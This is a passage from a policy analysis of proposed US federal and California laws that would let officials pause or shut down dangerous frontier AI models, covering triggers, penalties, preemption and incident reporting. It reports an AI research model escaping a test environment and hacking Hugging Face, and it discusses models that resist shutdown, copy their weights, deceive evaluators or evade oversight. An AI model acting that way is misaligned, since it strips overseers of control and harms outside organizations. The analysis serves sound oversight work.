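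OpenAI's text offers no emergency authority, since it leaves open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play. But OpenAI does give a good reason for common rules. In September it paused training and testing of its most capable models without knowing whether its rivals were taking comparable care. A statute could remove the disadvantage of pausing alone by applying the same threshold to OpenAI and its rivals.

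### The SAFE AI Act outline

Representatives Sara Jacobs (D-California), Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) and Don Beyer (D-Virginia) released their outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act on November 19, the day Trahan circulated her summary of a revised FRONTIER Act. The SAFE AI Act would require frontier laboratories to have safety frameworks, report incidents and disclose more about their work, with civil penalties for violations.

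The announcement from Rep. Sara Jacobs' office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), also promises "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" when they "pose a serious and immediate danger". "Targeted" suggests orders against particular models rather than a moratorium on the industry. The danger has to be immediate, so the power probably would not cover a weakness that might become catastrophic in a year.

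"Serious" could mean much less than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A lower threshold would let officials act earlier than under Anthropic's draft, but it would also give a hostile administration more room for abuse, unless the bill fixed a minimum level of harm or required strong evidence. The announcement promises due process but doesn't specify whether a developer would get a hearing before an order, or which court could overturn one. It also doesn't name the official who would decide or set a time limit on orders.

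The SAFE AI Act outline also leaves open whether the power to "stop" a model covers training and internal use. Jacobs justified the bill by pointing to models that break out of test environments and hack other companies. A power limited to released models would not cover the research model behind the Hugging Face breach, so the sponsors' own example is a good reason to cover internal use explicitly.

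The sponsors' position on state law is closer to Amodei's essay than to his company's draft. Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy wants to leave Utah and other states room to add safeguards. If the final text combines a federal minimum that states can exceed with a workable power to stop models, it could serve as the test that Bullock proposed for Anthropic. Beyer said the sponsors were still consulting experts on the text and working with the relevant committees.

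## The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: a pause written into the statute

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would require every developer to stop work on the most advanced AI models as soon as it became law. Because Congress would order the pause in the statute, no official would have to find that a particular model was dangerous. The bill would also permanently ban artificial superintelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at most mental work, and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence.

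Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the bill on September 3, 2026, and unveiled it on September 23 (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538). Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. In March, he had proposed a different pause, which would halt construction of new data centers until Congress enacted a law protecting the public from AI. The U.S. Senate (2026) sent that bill to its Commerce Committee.

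### What would stop and what would keep running

According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the pause applies to models trained with 10^25 or more computing operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. The sponsors plainly want to stop the training of new models above this bill's lower threshold. Fine-tuning an existing model above it presumably counts too, since it is further training.

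Companies such as OpenAI could probably keep selling their current models at first, but they couldn't train successors. The sponsors describe a pause in development, and deployment would require federal approval only later, under the new department's rules.

This makes the pause a poor tool against a finished model that turns out to be dangerous, such as one with a newly discovered jailbreak. Officials would need another power to take the model offline, unless one of the bill's permanent bans covered it.

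Stan reports that once the department's rules were in place, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that a developer would submit a plan before starting work on a model and get final approval before releasing it to the public. Romney's 2024 bill also required a government review before release, but it let companies train models in the meantime.

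The charter may be the department's strongest power over models already on the market, because a company that was refused one could no longer sell them. According to the sponsors' press release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the department would also monitor frontier models at every stage. It would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence and the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands or carrying out unauthorized cyberattacks.

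The word "supervise" suggests that the developer would delete the weights while officials checked the work. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft would have let officials seize and destroy a developer's hardware and software themselves. Removing a single capability is harder to supervise than deleting a model. A developer can train a model to refuse to help with cyberattacks, but a jailbreak may bring the ability back, so officials would have to decide how much resistance to jailbreaks was enough.

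### The definition of superintelligence

According to Stan, the bill as introduced defines artificial superintelligence as either a system that "exceeds" what people can do in most areas of mental work, or one that could work out how to destroy humanity or strip it of power, and then do so. The release says this includes overthrowing the federal government.

The definition had been broader three weeks earlier. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary released with the announcement, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains, as well as systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day of the announcement, and its president, Greg Brockman, said that the model could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, a common name for AI that equals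 human reasoning. If he was right, the first definition might have outlawed the model. The later definition makes that less likely because it uses the words "exceeds" and "most".

The new wording still doesn't settle whether the comparison is with an average adult or with the best specialist in each field, or what counts as a domain. A model could beat most people at law, chemistry and programming and still fail to plan a week of errands. Nobody can directly test whether a system is able to disempower humanity, so evaluators would have to infer it from narrower skills such as hacking and persuasion.

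This vagueness is more serious than it would be in an ordinary regulation because it could decide whether someone goes to prison. American courts strike down criminal laws that don't give ordinary people fair notice of what is forbidden. A developer may also not know how capable a model will be until training is finished, and by then the developer could already have committed the crime. The department's review of plans before development could help, but it would depend on forecasts that are often wrong.

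The sponsors' best answer is a list of more specific "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, they include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Roll Call reports that the bill bans systems with these characteristics, while Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. The difference matters because almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie if asked, so a ban on the capacity to deceive would cover most models on sale. A duty to watch for deception, and to act when a model deceives its own developers, would be much easier to defend.

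### Prison and the "corporate death penalty"

A person who violates or tries to get around the pause or the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, twice the maximum for willfully violating an order under the FRONTIER Act. The sponsors compare this penalty with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

Companies would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes this as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its corporate charter (not its charter from the new department) and permanently ends its business. A very rich company might treat the Kill Switch Act's daily fine as a cost of doing business, but no company could treat dissolution that way.

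The penalty's severity could also make it hard to use. A court would hesitate to dissolve a company whose models run in hospitals and banks because one team had fine-tuned a model it shouldn't have. When a company dissolves, its assets normally go to its creditors and then its shareholders, and its models would be among the most valuable of those assets. The department could have a superintelligent model destroyed, but the weights of a lesser model trained during the pause would remain, and somebody might want to buy them.

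### The argument against leaving it to discretion

The sponsors base their case mostly on how AI companies have behaved. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, presented the bill as a way to stop the companies from building machines that humans can't control. Major developers had said they would pause if their technology became hard to operate safely or advanced faster than their safeguards, and Sanders's office complained that none had taken meaningful steps to pause. This was a little harsh, since OpenAI had delayed some training after the July breach, and both OpenAI and Anthropic held back more work in the autumn. But each company still decides for itself when to pause and for how long. Casar told reporters that letting companies set safety limits by their own tolerance for risk "is not how this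 works in any other industry".

Much the same argument applies to officials, though the sponsors have not pressed it as far. Under both House bills of July, a Secretary must sign an emergency order. President Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". A Secretary who works for him would have a strong reason to wait for more evidence, and with a model that can copy itself or help make a pathogen, conclusive evidence may come too late. A pause written into law doesn't depend on an official's willingness to act, and the administration can't use it to single out a company it dislikes.

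Congress can't remove discretion altogether, because the Justice Department would have to prosecute violations, and an administration that disliked the law could decline to. But prosecutors have five years to bring most federal criminal charges, so an executive who trained a forbidden model under a friendly President could face charges under the next one, unless the first President issued a pardon.

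Some people inside the industry support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly and that "we shouldn't be playing such games", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, thinks the present course will most likely end in existential catastrophe. Others who take the danger seriously want something narrower. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who backed the Kill Switch Act, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach", and Amodei still rejects a general pause.

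### Foreign competition

The most common objection is that American developers would stop while Chinese ones carried on. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. The sponsors reply that the bill would make it American policy to pursue such agreements, along with allied coordination and export controls. In an interview excerpted in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar pointed to Cold War agreements.

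The comparison only partly supports his case. Most Cold War arms agreements bound both sides from the start, whereas this pause would begin before any negotiation had succeeded. The closest precedent is probably President Nixon's decision to give up the American biological weapons program in 1969, three years before an international ban. The Soviet Union signed the ban and then secretly built a much larger program. That history suggests that a country can stop first and still get a treaty, but that a treaty without inspections isn't worth much.

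Other countries might join. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports a similar push in Britain and says the campaign group ControlAI is working with legislators elsewhere on their own bans. A British ban would be useful, but it wouldn't answer an objection that is mainly about China.

How far the pause would set back the United States depends on its length. American laboratories might well keep their lead through a six-month pause, but probably not through a three-year one. During a pause that long, the United States would have to rely mainly on chip export controls to slow Chinese developers.

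### A low line for computing power

A threshold of 10^25 operations is low for 2026. Outside estimates put the training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about twice that figure. The pause would therefore stop companies from training even models no more capable than ones the public has used for years.

Amazon's Ergo, which Jeff Bezos unveiled on December 1, is a good test case because anyone can download its weights. Phillips (2026), in *Call Me A Radical*, quotes Bezos as saying that 55 billion of its parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) are active for each token, a word or piece of a word. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token, so Ergo would have crossed the line at about 30 trillion tokens, close to the amount developers have used to train other large models. Bezos invited customers to fine-tune Ergo and build it into their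 products. If Ergo is above the line and the pause covers fine-tuning, a small firm that adapted it could break the law after spending very little on computing.

Casar replied that the bill would not pause all AI systems and said he was excited about medical breakthroughs. The bill would still allow a small specialized model that reads scans, but not a hospital system built on a new general-purpose model. The better defense of a low limit is that training methods keep improving, so a limit that looks too strict today might catch a dangerous model next year that a limit of 10^26 would miss. Congress could keep the limit where it is and exempt minor fine-tuning of models already on the market.

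### A pause that ends when the hiring does

The pause has no end date. According to Stan, it would last until the new department is fully staffed and has set clear rules. The sponsors' release describes a looser condition, that the regulator be "up and running" with rules and a process for reviewing models. Taken literally, "fully staffed" could make the pause permanent, because large federal departments always have vacancies.

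Even under a sensible reading, the pause could last a long time. The Department of Homeland Security opened within months of the 2002 law that created it, but it absorbed 22 existing agencies and their employees. The Department of Artificial Intelligence would have to recruit experts whom AI companies pay far more than the government does. The Senate would have to confirm its leaders, Congress would have to fund it, and each step would give opponents of AI a chance to prolong the pause without voting for it.

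A President who opposed the pause could instead fill the department quickly with friendly appointees, publish short rules and declare the condition met. So although the sponsors removed discretion over starting the pause, the President would have discretion over ending it. In the meantime, the department meant to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities wouldn't be ready to deal with a model already in use.

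An advantage of this arrangement is that it would give companies a strong reason to lobby for the regulator's budget. Companies usually benefit when a regulator is slow to start, but under this bill they would lose money every day until it was ready. Limiting the pause to a fixed period, such as 18 months unless Congress votes to extend it, would keep most of that pressure and remove the risk that the pause becomes permanent through neglect.

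### Sanders's speech of December 2

Sanders called AI "a national emergency" on the Senate floor on December 2, 2026, and demanded a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. His statement had no legal effect because only the President can declare a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act of 1976. A declaration lets the President use only the powers that Congress has already written into other laws, such as IEEPA. None of those powers was written to stop an AI model, so even a declaration by Trump would not have started the pause Sanders wanted.

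Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders argued for urgency by citing disruptions to air travel, banking and email, and a British statement that November had seen more AI-assisted cyberattacks than the previous six months combined. He also quoted the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI leads to human extinction within a few decades. He said AI might turn out to be safe without action by Congress, but he "would be rather safe than sorry".

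Sanders also cited polls in which 70% of Americans opposed AI data centers in their communities and 81% thought Congress was doing too little to regulate AI. Yeni Şafak's *Sanders calls artificial intelligence ‘a national emergency’ in Senate speech* gives the same figures. The polls show wide support for some action on AI, but neither question was about a ban on superintelligence or a halt to training.

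Sanders said that if a restaurant made its customers sick, the health department would shut it down. That comparison fits the rival Kill Switch Act better than his own bill. A health department closes one restaurant after finding a problem there, much as the Kill Switch Act would have Homeland Security act against one company after an incident. Sanders's bill is closer to closing every large kitchen until the city has hired its inspectors. The restaurant comparison doesn't justify such a broad pause, though the pause could still be right if a single mistake might kill everyone, as he fears.

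Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill in the Congress that starts in January 2027, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026). The current version lapses with the 119th Congress, so the bill will need a new number and new committee referrals. When he introduced the current version, the Los Angeles Times considered it unlikely to pass.

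## California: from the vetoed SB 1047 to a recommended shutdown power

The California Legislature has gone further than Congress. In 2024, it passed a bill requiring developers to be able to shut down their most expensive models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In November 2026, after AI agents had attacked several outside organizations, his administration recommended letting state officials order a shutdown. Giving them that power would require a new law, and Newsom leaves office on January 4, 2027.

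### The off switch in SB 1047

California State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, mainly covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of it.

A full shutdown meant stopping the model's training, the model itself and all its derivatives, including unmodified copies and fine-tuned versions. The federal Kill Switch Act doesn't require an ability to stop training. SB 1047 also required the developer to describe in advance the conditions under which it would shut a model down, and to consider whether doing so could disrupt critical infrastructure.

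The duty covered only models and derivatives under the developer's control, so the developer didn't have to be able to stop a copy if someone had downloaded or stolen the weights. A separate duty filled part of this gap by requiring cloud companies to be able to cut off any customer that rented enough computing power to train a covered model, but a copy on somebody's private machines would have kept running.

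SB 1047 would not have let any state official order a shutdown, but it would have barred a developer from releasing a covered model, or using it for much beyond training and evaluation, if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties. The Attorney General could have sued over a violation and asked for an injunction, damages and, in cases of actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety, a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model.

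A judge could therefore have taken a dangerous model off the market, much as under Anthropic's 2026 draft, and the danger didn't have to be imminent. But the evaluation exception would have given OpenAI a good defense in July 2026, because the Hugging Face breach began during a test.

### The veto and the dispute over open weights

Wiener argued that lawmakers usually wait for a technology to do harm before they act. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed him, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. The California Chamber of Commerce argued in a statement that the bill would have stifled innovation and threatened the state's position as the global hub of innovation.

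Critics also feared that the bill would crush open-source AI, according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*. The shutdown duty gave little reason for that fear because it applied only to models the developer controlled. A stronger reason was the duty to take reasonable care that derivatives didn't pose unreasonable risks of critical harm. A company can't supervise what strangers do with published weights, so a cautious one might have stopped publishing its largest models.

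The bill would have limited that burden by making anyone who spent more than $10 million and used enough computing power to fine-tune a covered model responsible for the result. Meta's largest open model at the time was also well below the computing threshold. The critics were worried mainly about future models, and their concern about those was reasonable.

Newsom raised a different objection in his veto message of September 29, 2024. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that he wrote the bill could give the public a "false sense of security" because it covered large, expensive models and ignored smaller, specialized ones. He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, even if no one was using the model in a high-risk setting.

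These are reasons to write a better bill, but not very good reasons to let developers of the largest models do without an off switch. Small models can be dangerous too, but the state could have added rules for them later. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, thezvi also disputed how strict the standards were, arguing that most of the required safeguards came down to having, publishing and following a safety policy.

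### SB 53 kept the reports and dropped the switch

Newsom signed a narrower bill by Wiener, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and creates a channel for reporting critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it presents an imminent threat, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). The California Legislature's *SB 53* also requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

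SB 53 gives the state no power to stop a model. It dropped SB 1047's requirements for a shutdown capability and outside audits, along with its ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The Attorney General can seek a civil penalty from a developer that breaks the rules, but a developer that publishes its framework, follows it and reports on time has complied, even if its model is dangerous.

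The state may not hear about a loss of control. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) explains that the reporting duty mainly covers incidents that involve death, injury or an actual catastrophe. A developer would probably not have to report that its model broke into another company's servers if no one was hurt.

The amended version of New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on disclosure and penalties and doesn't let officials order a shutdown. Illinois's SB 315 probably takes the same approach and gives officials no such power, since CalMatters describes the law as similar to SB 53.

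### Independent checkers

In September 2026, Newsom signed two bills that could give the state better evidence about dangerous models. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organizations, like those in the FRONTIER Act, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. On September 18, he ordered agencies to speed up both and to study measures he had rejected in 2024, including a compulsory off switch.

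Even at the faster pace, the state has until May 1, 2027 to publish its criteria for the verification organizations and until December 1, 2027 to complete key work on the registry, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. If lawmakers created an emergency power in early 2027, officials would have to do without these organizations' help for some months.

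These auditors could have the same reason to be lenient as the paid evaluators in Anthropic's draft. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to keep good relations with the laboratories (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, 2026). The administration's November report recommends that the state license the auditors and consider assigning evaluations to them itself.

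### The shutdown power recommended in November

The Government Operations Agency prepared the 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, with the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts. Newsom released it on November 18. Under its recommendations, the state would set baseline safety standards, and independent bodies would test models during training, development and deployment. Developers would also need a verified plan for containing a dangerous model (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026).

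The plan would be broader than SB 1047's off switch. According to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, developers would work with cloud companies on procedures to stop training, disable autonomous agents and restrict access. Outside specialists would regularly test whether a model could resist a shutdown or copy itself to other servers.

**Trigger.** UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials could order an immediate halt if they had strong evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people would lose control of the model. The developer would get the first chance to deal with the danger. Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* says the state could step in when the developer "cannot or will not contain it". Neither House bill makes a developer's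 failure a condition of an order, although the FRONTIER Act normally gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem.

This condition protects a company that responds well. OpenAI had deactivated the research model behind the Hugging Face breach by the time the public learned of the breach, so California would have had little reason to order a shutdown. The condition could also delay a shutdown if a company kept promising that a fix was nearly ready. A statute could prevent this by letting officials set a deadline, perhaps of a few hours, after which they could treat the developer as having failed to fix the problem.

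Ordering a developer to contain its model will achieve little if the developer cannot do so. The order would need to go to the cloud company whose machines are running the model, and the statute should say so.

Published accounts describe "state officials" as holding the shutdown power but don't identify the office that would sign an order. The Office of Emergency Services would investigate after each shutdown and update the state's safety guidance. If that office also issued the orders, it would be investigating its own decisions, so a different agency or an outside panel should do one of the two jobs.

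An order would take effect immediately and stay in force during court review, but the developer could ask the court for a temporary injunction. That would give developers quicker access to a judge than the FRONTIER Act, which can delay ordinary court review for 45 days. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed.

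No published account mentions a fixed expiry date for orders or a penalty for defying them, and lawmakers would have to decide both. They would also have to define how close a catastrophe must be to count as imminent, which was a weak point in the FRONTIER Act.

The report also recommends requiring developers to report critical incidents within 48 hours and imminent catastrophic risks within 24. It recommends extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees.

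### A standby cap on AI that builds AI

Another recommendation would give the state standby authority to cap recursive self-improvement if automated AI research created a material risk of catastrophe. AI Special Session's *Newsom*, a campaign page, quotes the report: "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately." Bullock, of LawAI, praised the report for including a ban on recursive self-improvement, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026), but "ban" overstates the recommendation.

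The campaigners want lawmakers to impose the cap now because they fear it may be too late once the danger is clear. They have a point about speed. If each generation of models helps build the next one faster, an agency that waits for clear evidence could be a generation behind. But the state would need to measure what it caps, and it doesn't yet know how much computing each company devotes to automated research. Requiring companies to disclose that figure, as the report recommends, is a sensible first step. The legislature could also set a deadline for the agency to either impose a cap or explain publicly why it hasn't.

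### What Becerra has promised

Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly with the legislature to put "real shutdown authority into the law". This is a firmer position than he took during the campaign. In September, his spokesperson didn't answer when CalMatters asked whether he would carry out the recommendations Newsom had just ordered (*Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to Newsom's new AI safety guidelines*, 2026). His Republican opponent, Steve Hilton, called the off switch "a gimmick". Becerra has described the report as a starting point, so he hasn't committed to its trigger or its safeguards.

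Newsom said on November 23 that his administration had drafted legislation he wanted lawmakers to pass within 30 days. The legislative calendar makes passage by then unlikely. The new legislature meets for about two hours on December 7 and then breaks until January 4, the day Becerra takes office, as the legislative expert Chris Micheli explains in KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026). Bills from the previous session died on November 30, so lawmakers will have to start again.

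On December 1, Newsom announced he would issue an executive order the following week to let agencies begin preparing for the new laws. According to CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026), he said four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations. The order could save time, but it can't give officials a shutdown power that the legislature hasn't enacted.

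### Could one state switch off a nationwide model?

California could probably enforce a nationwide shutdown order against the most important AI companies, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. A California court can order a company based in the state to stop doing something anywhere in the country, and can hold it in contempt if it refuses. The state would find it harder to enforce an order against a developer based elsewhere, and would have little hope of enforcing one against a Chinese company with no staff or assets in California.

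A developer would probably challenge a shutdown order under the Commerce Clause, which courts read as limiting how far one state can regulate business in another. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from closely confined pigs, even though most of the affected farmers were in other states. California could cite that ruling to defend an order that stopped sales to Californians, even if the order also affected business in other states.

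A nationwide shutdown would go further than the pork law, which applied only to sales in California. The Court has been much less tolerant of states directly regulating transactions wholly outside their borders, and a developer would argue that California does this if it cuts off an Ohio hospital served from a Virginia data center. California could reply that it was regulating a California company whose staff decide in California whether the model runs. That argument is good against a California developer in a real emergency, but weaker if the developer is based elsewhere or the risk is speculative.

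An order limited to users in California would be easier to defend but often useless. Developers can estimate users' locations from their network addresses, which is easier than checking their nationality, as the Commerce Department in effect required Anthropic to do in June. But users can disguise their location, and an attacker in Nevada could still use the model against a hospital in Los Angeles.

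A nationwide order also raises a democratic objection, because people in the 49 other states could lose a service they depend on through a decision by officials they can't vote out. The order could also interrupt federal agencies' work, which would invite a separate constitutional challenge because a state can't directly regulate the federal government. An exception letting federal agencies keep using the model in isolation would remove some of that difficulty.

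### What a federal ceiling would leave

The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause would probably allow a state shutdown power but block the new audit and reporting duties that the November report recommends. California could then have the legal authority to stop a model but lose most of its best ways of finding out when a shutdown is needed. It would have to rely on whistleblowers, news reports and whatever information Commerce chose to share.

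A broader federal limit on state AI laws could remove the shutdown power itself. In 2025, congressional Republicans proposed a 10-year ban on all state AI regulation, which would presumably have covered it. Even a federal law that didn't mention state shutdowns could block one, because courts set aside state action that obstructs a federal scheme. If the Commerce Department lifted its order after finding a model safe again, and California kept its own order in place, the developer would have a strong case for ignoring California's order.

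Congress could avoid this dispute by letting a state's order stand until a federal official rules on the same danger. California could then act first if the federal government was slow, but no state could keep a model shut down after a federal official had examined the evidence and disagreed.

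## Preparedness and incident-response bills that stop short of shutdown powers

A shutdown order is only one step in handling an AI emergency. Somebody first has to tell the government that a model has become dangerous, and officials need tests and experts to judge how serious the danger is. Agencies may also have to repair hacked computers or contain a disease, whether or not the model is still running. Congress can assign all of this work without giving anyone the power to shut down a model. It assigned some of the work in the annual defense act in December 2025, and several pending bills would add more.

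### Seven days to tell Commerce

Representative Moran introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), H.R. 9477, on June 25, four weeks before he and Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Moran's office posted a draft dated June 23, which could differ slightly from the introduced text. Under the draft, a developer must report dangerous behavior to the Commerce Department within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that it occurred. Commerce must require faster reports when the risk is imminent or ongoing, but the draft doesn't set that deadline. The Kill Switch Act gives developers 15 days to report, and the FRONTIER Act gives them 72 hours.

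Developers would have to report a model that tries to evade oversight, deceive its evaluators, resist shutdown or get into systems without permission. They would also have to report stolen weights and any discovery that a model could seriously help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. The Kill Switch Act gives the government no power to act on some of these dangers, such as theft.

The draft also requires developers to report near misses, meaning serious incidents that were reasonably likely to happen and that only luck prevented, for instance because an outside company happened to block the attack. This is a good rule because a near miss can expose the same weakness as a disaster.

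The July breach would probably have had to be reported under the draft. The draft excludes behavior that a developer's test was designed to elicit, but only if the model is not in production use and the behavior doesn't suggest how the model would act in production. OpenAI's test was designed to elicit cyberattacks, not an escape. If the June 27 alert gave OpenAI reason to believe that its agents were seeking unauthorized access, a report would have been due by July 4, before the break-in at Hugging Face.

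All of this depends on Commerce deciding which models and developers the law covers. It has 180 days to write the rules, using "capability or other thresholds". A capability threshold could cover a laboratory with no revenue, but the developer may be the only one who knows what an unreleased model can do. Commerce would need either a rule that developers can apply to their own models or some other way to learn about each model so it could name it.

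Commerce could issue orders, subpoena records, require "corrective action" and fine a developer up to $2 million a day. The draft grants these powers "to enforce this section", and the section only requires developers to report. "Corrective action" would therefore be a weak basis for ordering a model shut down, though a lawyer might argue for that reading.

The draft also bars federal, state and local governments from using the reported information to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it, except to enforce the reporting duty. That protection should make companies more candid. A separate exception lets agencies use the information to respond to a risk to national security or public safety.

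The exception would matter a lot if Congress also passed an emergency power. A developer could object that its own report can't be used as evidence against it in an administrative proceeding, including a hearing on a FRONTIER Act order. Commerce would answer that an emergency order responds to a public-safety risk, and it would probably win. Congress could avoid the dispute by naming emergency orders in the exception.

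The House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). Two Democrats, George Whitesides and Sara Jacobs, became cosponsors in August, according to PRIA's *AI Incident Reporting Act*.

### Voluntary reports and voluntary standards

The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, is milder. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's technical standards agency, set up a voluntary program for reporting AI flaws. NIST would consult the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and keep a national database.

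Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024), in *Message Incoming*, argued for a voluntary federal reporting hub. They asked whether a laboratory that found a dangerous new capability would tell the world, tell the government in confidence or quietly patch the model. A voluntary program makes it easier to tell the government, but the laboratory can still patch the model and tell no one. Such a program suits ordinary flaws, which companies have little reason to hide, better than an incident that could make a company lose its most valuable product.

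The House Science Committee approved a similar voluntary-reporting bill by voice vote in September 2024, five days after its introduction, but Open States' *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024) lists no later action.

The American Leadership in AI Act (H.R. 8516) would help more with testing. The bill, which Lieu and Jay Obernolte introduced on April 27, 2026, combines more than 20 bipartisan proposals (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance American Leadership*, 2026). It would create a Center for AI Standards at NIST and shared computing for researchers. *Representatives Lieu, Obernolte Introduce AI Bill* (MacKenzie) describes the standards, testing frameworks and evaluation tools for laboratories as voluntary, like the testing that President Trump's June executive order set up. Developers would therefore have no deadline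 for testing a model and no duty to stop if it failed.

Common tests would be valuable in an emergency. If every laboratory measured its models' cyberattack skills the same way, an official could compare an alarming result with the results for models already on the market. That might have helped settle the June dispute over Fable 5. H.R. 8516 also addresses whistleblower protections, which the FRONTIER Act lacks.

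The bill's breadth makes it hard to pass, even though its provisions are mild. It went to seven House committees, according to the U.S. Congress record, *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026). LegiScan's *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) shows that it was still pending in the Science Committee in September.

### Protecting weights from theft

A shutdown order can't stop someone from running a stolen copy of a model's weights, so the best protection is to prevent the theft. The *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025), H.R. 3919, would assign this problem to the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency that also protects sensitive government networks.

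The NSA would write an "AI Security Playbook" on how foreign governments and other well-resourced attackers might steal advanced AI, and how developers could detect, prevent and respond to these attempts. The agency would send Congress a first report within 90 days of enactment and a final one within 270 days.

The playbook would also have to identify levels of security that need "substantial involvement" by the government, and describe a hypothetical project to build advanced AI in a secure government facility. The bill specifies that this does not authorize any regulatory or enforcement action. Even if the NSA concluded that only the government could keep a certain model safe, the bill would not give any official the power to take custody of it.

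Representative Darin LaHood introduced the House bill with three cosponsors in June 2025, and it went to the Intelligence Committee. FedScoop reports that Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly introduced a Senate version. In December 2025 Congress enacted a more limited provision, Section 6601 of the defense act. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025) requires the NSA to publish guidance on theft and sabotage by "nation-state adversaries", but sets no deadline and makes collaboration with companies voluntary. It drops the House bill's security levels, hypothetical government project, reports to Congress and coverage of rich criminal groups.

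Neither text is written for a model that copies its own weights to another computer, though some of the same defenses would help, such as limits on how much data can leave a server. H.R. 9477 would address this case more explicitly by requiring a developer to report a model that tries to send its weights outside a testing environment without permission.

### What the defense acts require

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) every year, which makes it an attractive vehicle for AI provisions that might not pass alone. The act for fiscal 2026 became law on December 18, 2025. Its most relevant sections are these:

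| Section | What it requires | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| 1513 | The Defense Department writes security standards for the AI it acquires, including model weights, and applies them to contractors | Progress update due June 16, 2026 |
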